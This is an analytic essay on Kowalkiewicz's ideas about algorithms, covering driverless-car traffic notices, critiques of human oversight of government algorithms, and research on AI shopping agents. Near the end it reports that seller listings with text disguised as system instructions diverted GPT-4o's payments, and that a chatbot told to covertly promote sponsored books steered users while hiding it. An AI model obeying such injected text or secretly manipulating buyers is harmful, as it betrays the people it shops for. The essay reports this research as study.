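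A second California law, AB 1777, addresses his question about who would get the ticket after the driverless car moved off during a police stop. Police can now write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car appears to break a traffic law while driving itself. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* explains that the notice goes to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2024).

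A notice is weaker than a ticket in one respect. Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. But the DMV controls the permits these companies need and, according to the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers, can restrict or revoke them if violations continue. That is probably a better threat than a fine, because a fine designed for one careless driver means little to a company with a fleet, and a software fault may affect every car that runs the software.

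Kowalkiewicz had also asked how people were supposed to communicate with such cars. Manufacturers now have to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency crews. From July 1, 2026, emergency officials can also send a manufacturer a message marking off an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area (California Legislature, 2024).

### Late rules and literate customers

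Kowalkiewicz has given two rather different accounts of what governments can contribute. At the Sydney launch in March 2024, he hoped for global rules that would override those of digital corporations. He had been less hopeful five or six years earlier, when he watched members of the US Congress question Mark Zuckerberg and found it "absolutely ridiculous". He thought the questions had since become more sophisticated, and he liked the thinking he saw in Europe. He was less impressed by Australia, joking that having an "interim" AI strategy was like having an interim wife until a good one came along.

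Later that year, in the Masters and Robots interview, Kowalkiewicz ranked AI literacy above regulation because, he said, governments respond to crises instead of anticipating them. He argued that if enough people ask what happens to their data and why, market pressure may lead companies to be more open.

Kowalkiewicz's views are compatible up to a point, since he can want governments to restrain large technology companies and still expect them to do it slowly. California's AB 1777 is an example of the delay he expects. The governor approved it six months after the Sydney launch, but it didn't take effect until July 2026. Literacy also helps explain his optimism about government, since legislators who understand the technology should write better rules.

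The ranking is harder to defend. Moffatt needed no new AI regulation to win, because the ordinary law of negligence already covered a company's carelessness with its chatbot. Kowalkiewicz sensibly wants people to verify what AI tells them, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. If literacy comes first, customers who fail to double-check a bad chatbot can easily end up bearing the loss. The students of 2020 had a different problem, because they could understand exactly how the algorithm worked and still have no way to opt out.

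From December 2026, Australia's privacy law will require organizations to disclose their use of automated decisions. That should help people find out that software was involved, but they will also need someone with the power to change the result.

### Approval before use

Kowalkiewicz's usual safeguard is a human in the loop. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

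| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by having someone rubber-stamp each decision |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People often overrule algorithms when they shouldn't, and follow them when they should overrule them |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines "meaningful" |

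Some of the evidence for the second objection comes from American courts, where judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Like the research that the EDPS reviewed, most of Green's evidence suggests that people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes. One exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helped them decide which families to investigate.

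Green's more troubling objection is that human oversight can shift blame. A human overseer can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When it fails, the agency that chose it and the company that sold it can blame the junior official who approved the decision, much as Air Canada tried to blame its software.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works in practice. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

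This procedure might have helped in 2020. Ofqual defended the formula in a long report, but the report already included that summer's results when it was published. If schools had been able to examine a full justification beforehand, a school with no recent A*s could have worked out what would happen to its best student. But there was little time between March, when the government canceled the exams, and early June, when schools submitted their grades and rankings.

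Public approval also wouldn't protect everyone, even with more time to seek it. Most families might have been content with a formula that kept grades stable but did the most harm to unusually good students at schools with poor results. Those students would still have needed an appeal. Green is wary of relying on appeals because they leave the work to people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to pursue one. An agency can reduce that burden by explaining how to appeal when it sends the decision, and by giving the reviewer the power to change it before any relevant deadline, such as the start of a university course.

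## Preparing for algorithms as customers

Kowalkiewicz takes his mother's question about advertising to a refrigerator seriously, because companies already do something similar. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas recording, he points out that businesses work out how Google ranks web pages and try to push their own up the list. They are marketing to an algorithm to reach the people who use it. The difference with a fridge that shops is that its owner might never see the list.

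### Selling through an algorithm

Kowalkiewicz uses the term B2A2C, short for business-to-algorithm-to-consumer, for sales in which an algorithm more or less becomes the customer and a person supervises it. He told QUT in 2020 that anyone who had bought a flight through a price comparison site had almost certainly made such a purchase already. He and his colleagues sorted the software that does this buying into nine classes, by how complex the task is and how much of it the software automates.

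Kowalkiewicz also tried this himself. According to *What algorithms can do*, a review of his book for India's Business Standard (Datta, 2024), face masks were selling out that year in the seconds between placing an order and paying for it. He hired a bot to check the website of the clothing manufacturer Bonds every five minutes. The "sold out" message was part of a photo, so the bot had to analyze images. When Bonds restocked, eight masks were in his cart within five minutes.

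But Bonds had also added a page selling the masks in packs of three. He missed a saving of about $20 because he had set up the bot to check only whether one product was available. He noted that the same oversight could be expensive for someone buying a few hundred masks.

### Where others can steer a purchase

Suppose a household tells its fridge to keep butter in stock. Other parties can influence the result at every step.

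| Step | What happens | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The household asks for butter, perhaps with a price limit | The device maker, through default settings |
| Search | The fridge looks for shops and products | The device maker, by allowing only one shop; shops, by blocking bots |
| Ranking | The software compares the products and picks one | Sellers, through prices and descriptions; the shopping platform, through page order and badges |
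| Payment | The fridge pays, with or without asking first | The device maker or platform, by deciding when a person must approve |
| Delivery | A courier brings the butter | The shop, by substituting another brand |

Control over the search is especially powerful, because a fridge tied to a shop can't buy a cheaper butter that the shop doesn't sell. Datta mentions that Amazon and Google have been fined for algorithms that steered shoppers toward their own products.

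Amazon's Dash Button, a small button that reordered one product from one shop, was an extreme example of a tied device. It had no screen to show the price. German courts ruled against it. Sarah Daly's *Book Review*, written for people who work in customer experience, describes this more broadly as a ban in Europe and treats it as a lesson in transparency and informed consent. A self-stocking fridge could offer far more choice, but it could also leave its owner knowing less than someone who pressed a Dash Button, who at least knew what they were ordering and when.

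The payment step is unsettled too. Banks, merchants and card networks have rules about who bears the loss from fraud or a disputed charge. In MIT IDE's *AI agents want to shop for you*, a former chief data officer at Visa says the industry is still negotiating whether and how those rules apply to AI agents.

### Bots for everyone, or for nobody

Kowalkiewicz gives the example of Botter Boy Nova, a YouTuber who rents about two dozen bots to buy sought-after sneakers, which he then resells. When the shop's website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, the bots pass it to him to solve and then continue shopping. In the video Kowalkiewicz showed, two of the bots managed to buy a pair.

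If each of 24 bots has an independent one-in-12 chance of getting a pair, their owner has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one. Someone making a single attempt has about an 8 percent chance. Kowalkiewicz leaves open whether to ban such bots or give everybody one. He notes that people already use them to book national park campsites.

Giving everyone a bot wouldn't create any more sneakers, and people who could afford more or faster bots would still have an advantage. A ban on bots is hard to enforce with CAPTCHAs, because they check whether a person is present, and Botter Boy Nova is present when his bots run. For scarce goods, a shop would do better to hold a draw with one entry per verified customer, because having more or faster bots would then not help.

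In the Masters and Robots interview, Kowalkiewicz also asks whether people and bots should see the same products, and whether shops should reserve some products for people. It makes sense to reserve campsites for people, but there is very little reason to reserve everyday goods such as butter. For those goods, it matters more that shops give bots and people the same prices and facts, so that someone whose fridge orders food can check whether its purchases were reasonable.

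### How many customers are algorithms?

According to Kowalkiewicz, only one in 20 users of smart assistants shopped with them in 2020. In 2024 he told QUT that his coffee machine would soon order its own beans for delivery by drone, and that a fridge would probably plan the week's meals and buy the groceries.

So far, people have been more willing to take an algorithm's advice than to let it buy for them. Interaktywnie.com's *AI już robi zakupy za ludzi* (2026) ("AI Already Shops for People") reports that agents in some markets can find a product, compare offers, fill in the order form and take the purchase as far as payment, but a person usually still approves it. The same Polish trade site's *Agent AI zrobi zakupy za klienta* (2026) reports that 85 percent of consumers are open to AI help finding the best offer, but only 9 percent would let it buy by itself under rules they had set.

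Actual orders are even rarer. Rzeczpospolita's *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb* (November 2026) reported that AI agents had ordered just four Uber rides and a few hundred DoorDash deliveries in a week, and had made a negligible share of Airbnb bookings.

Kowalkiewicz's prediction about the fridge was premature, but businesses still have reason to prepare. More than half of Polish online shoppers already use AI tools, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Agent AI zmienia zakupy* (2026), and a shop can lose a sale if an AI tool leaves it off a list of recommendations, even when a person makes the purchase. The newspaper also reports that nearly 60 percent of Polish online shops are "invisible" to algorithms. Those shops need to make their product information readable by software before they try to influence what it recommends.

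### What persuades an algorithm

Researchers have begun to answer the question about the fridge with experiments. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave three AI models about 4,000 pages each and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. From the models' choices they estimated a weight, β, for each feature. If a model picks a product with probability *p*, adding a feature changes that probability to:

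p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform had a weight of 1.06, which raises how often the model picks a product from 10 percent of the time to 24.3 percent. The table shows the new percentage for each model, starting from the same 10 percent.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
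| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |

Position also had a large effect. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4, choosing among eight otherwise identical products, would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the top left corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The platform decides both the layout and who gets the badge, so it may have more influence over an AI shopper than the seller does.

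Sellers still have some influence. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description, three-quarters of the tests showed no clear effect, but a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a sentence about a product is worth. They added the sentence to one of two closely matched products, then raised that product's price until the AI model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, calling headphones a best-selling model chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9 percent of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. With "Only a few left in stock" added, GPT-4o chose the product 95 percent of the time at equal prices, but the sentence was worth only 1.6 percent of the price, so it was useful only as a tiebreaker. The same sentence backfired with Claude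 Sonnet, which chose the scarce product only 19 percent of the time at equal prices.

The relevance of a recommendation also mattered. One from "audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones but about 2 percent on a coffee machine. The models could not check whether the recommendation was real, so a dishonest seller could have gained as much as an honest one.

These experiments mostly used older models, and a fridge maker might choose a different kind of model. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, tested three "decision models", which choose among options without writing any text. They are fast and cheap, with an average run through a six-item grocery shop taking 5.8 seconds and costing about a tenth of a cent. In each category, the model chose between two products. Without a nudge, it picked the target product 47 to 49 percent of the time. Labeling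 that product as having the highest customer satisfaction raised this to between 75 and 96 percent, and preselecting it raised the rate to between 97.5 and 99.9 percent. If a fridge ran on such a model, a shop could decide nearly every purchase by preselecting the products.

The seller may be an algorithm too. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers and a colleague simulated markets in which AI agents bought from other AI agents representing Mexican restaurants or building contractors. They scored each purchase as:

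U = V × F − P

*V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price, and *P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who wants free parking and tacos that cost $20 on average therefore gains $20 by paying that price at a restaurant that offers both, but loses $20 if the restaurant has no free parking.

The buying agents did well when the researchers handed them the three best matches, but worse when they had to search. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. This gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying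 faster than from improving its food.

Outright manipulation worked on only some models. Several restaurants' descriptions contained fake awards, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while the disguised instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business.

Kowalkiewicz is right that companies will have to learn how to sell to algorithms, but algorithms differ, and a tactic that makes one model more likely to choose a product can make another less likely to. The safest investment is a better product at a lower price, since all three models that Allouah and colleagues studied were more likely to choose products with higher ratings and lower prices. Even a lower price can fail if the difference is small. When the discount was slight, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise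 identical products about 9 percent of the time.

### Whose side the agent is on

The agents discussed so far were at least supposed to work for the buyer, but a company that provides a shopping assistant may want it to serve other interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

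An upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against Kowalkiewicz's view that AI literacy matters more than regulation, because more than half of these people chose what the chatbot was selling even though they knew what it was doing. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded only 40.7 percent of people, but hardly anyone could identify the books it had promoted.

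Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents* describes the work of two legal scholars who propose "algorithmic nutrition labels", among other measures. Labels could help people choose an assistant. The e-book experiment suggests that they would help less once the conversation has started, so regulators may also need to restrict who can pay to have an assistant recommend things.

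### What rules 4 to 9 ask of a firm

The last six of Kowalkiewicz's nine rules deal most directly with new products and customers. They are broad, but several take on a practical meaning when the customers are algorithms.

The coffee machine that orders beans fits both "launch new value propositions" and "build digital ecosystems". Its maker would sell a steady supply of coffee as well as the machine, and would need a roaster, a payment company and a courier to provide that supply. Kowalkiewicz told QUT that manufacturers will have to learn to build devices like this, and retailers to sell to them.

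"Start a digital evolution" and "stay curious" are good advice because algorithmic customers keep changing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products that hadn't changed. A retailer should therefore retest its listings whenever a major model is updated. Datta thinks that every rule except "stay curious" could change, which seems fair, since a specific tactic for selling to an algorithm may work only until the next release.

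"Create a bold future" gives a retailer much less to act on. "Maximize customer value" is harder to follow than it sounds, because it belongs to the Relationship Saturation part of RACERS. A fridge that plans a family's dinners needs a detailed record of what the family eats. Its maker could use that record to help the family waste less food, or to work out how much more they would pay for butter before complaining.

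Kowalkiewicz himself warned Masters and Robots that algorithms can monitor people constantly, manipulate what they want and narrow their choices. A company that saturates its relationships with customers would be well placed to do all three. He doesn't say where a helpful relationship should stop, but a firm could set its own limits by letting customers see why the fridge chose each product, switch to another shop, and take their shopping history to a different brand of fridge.
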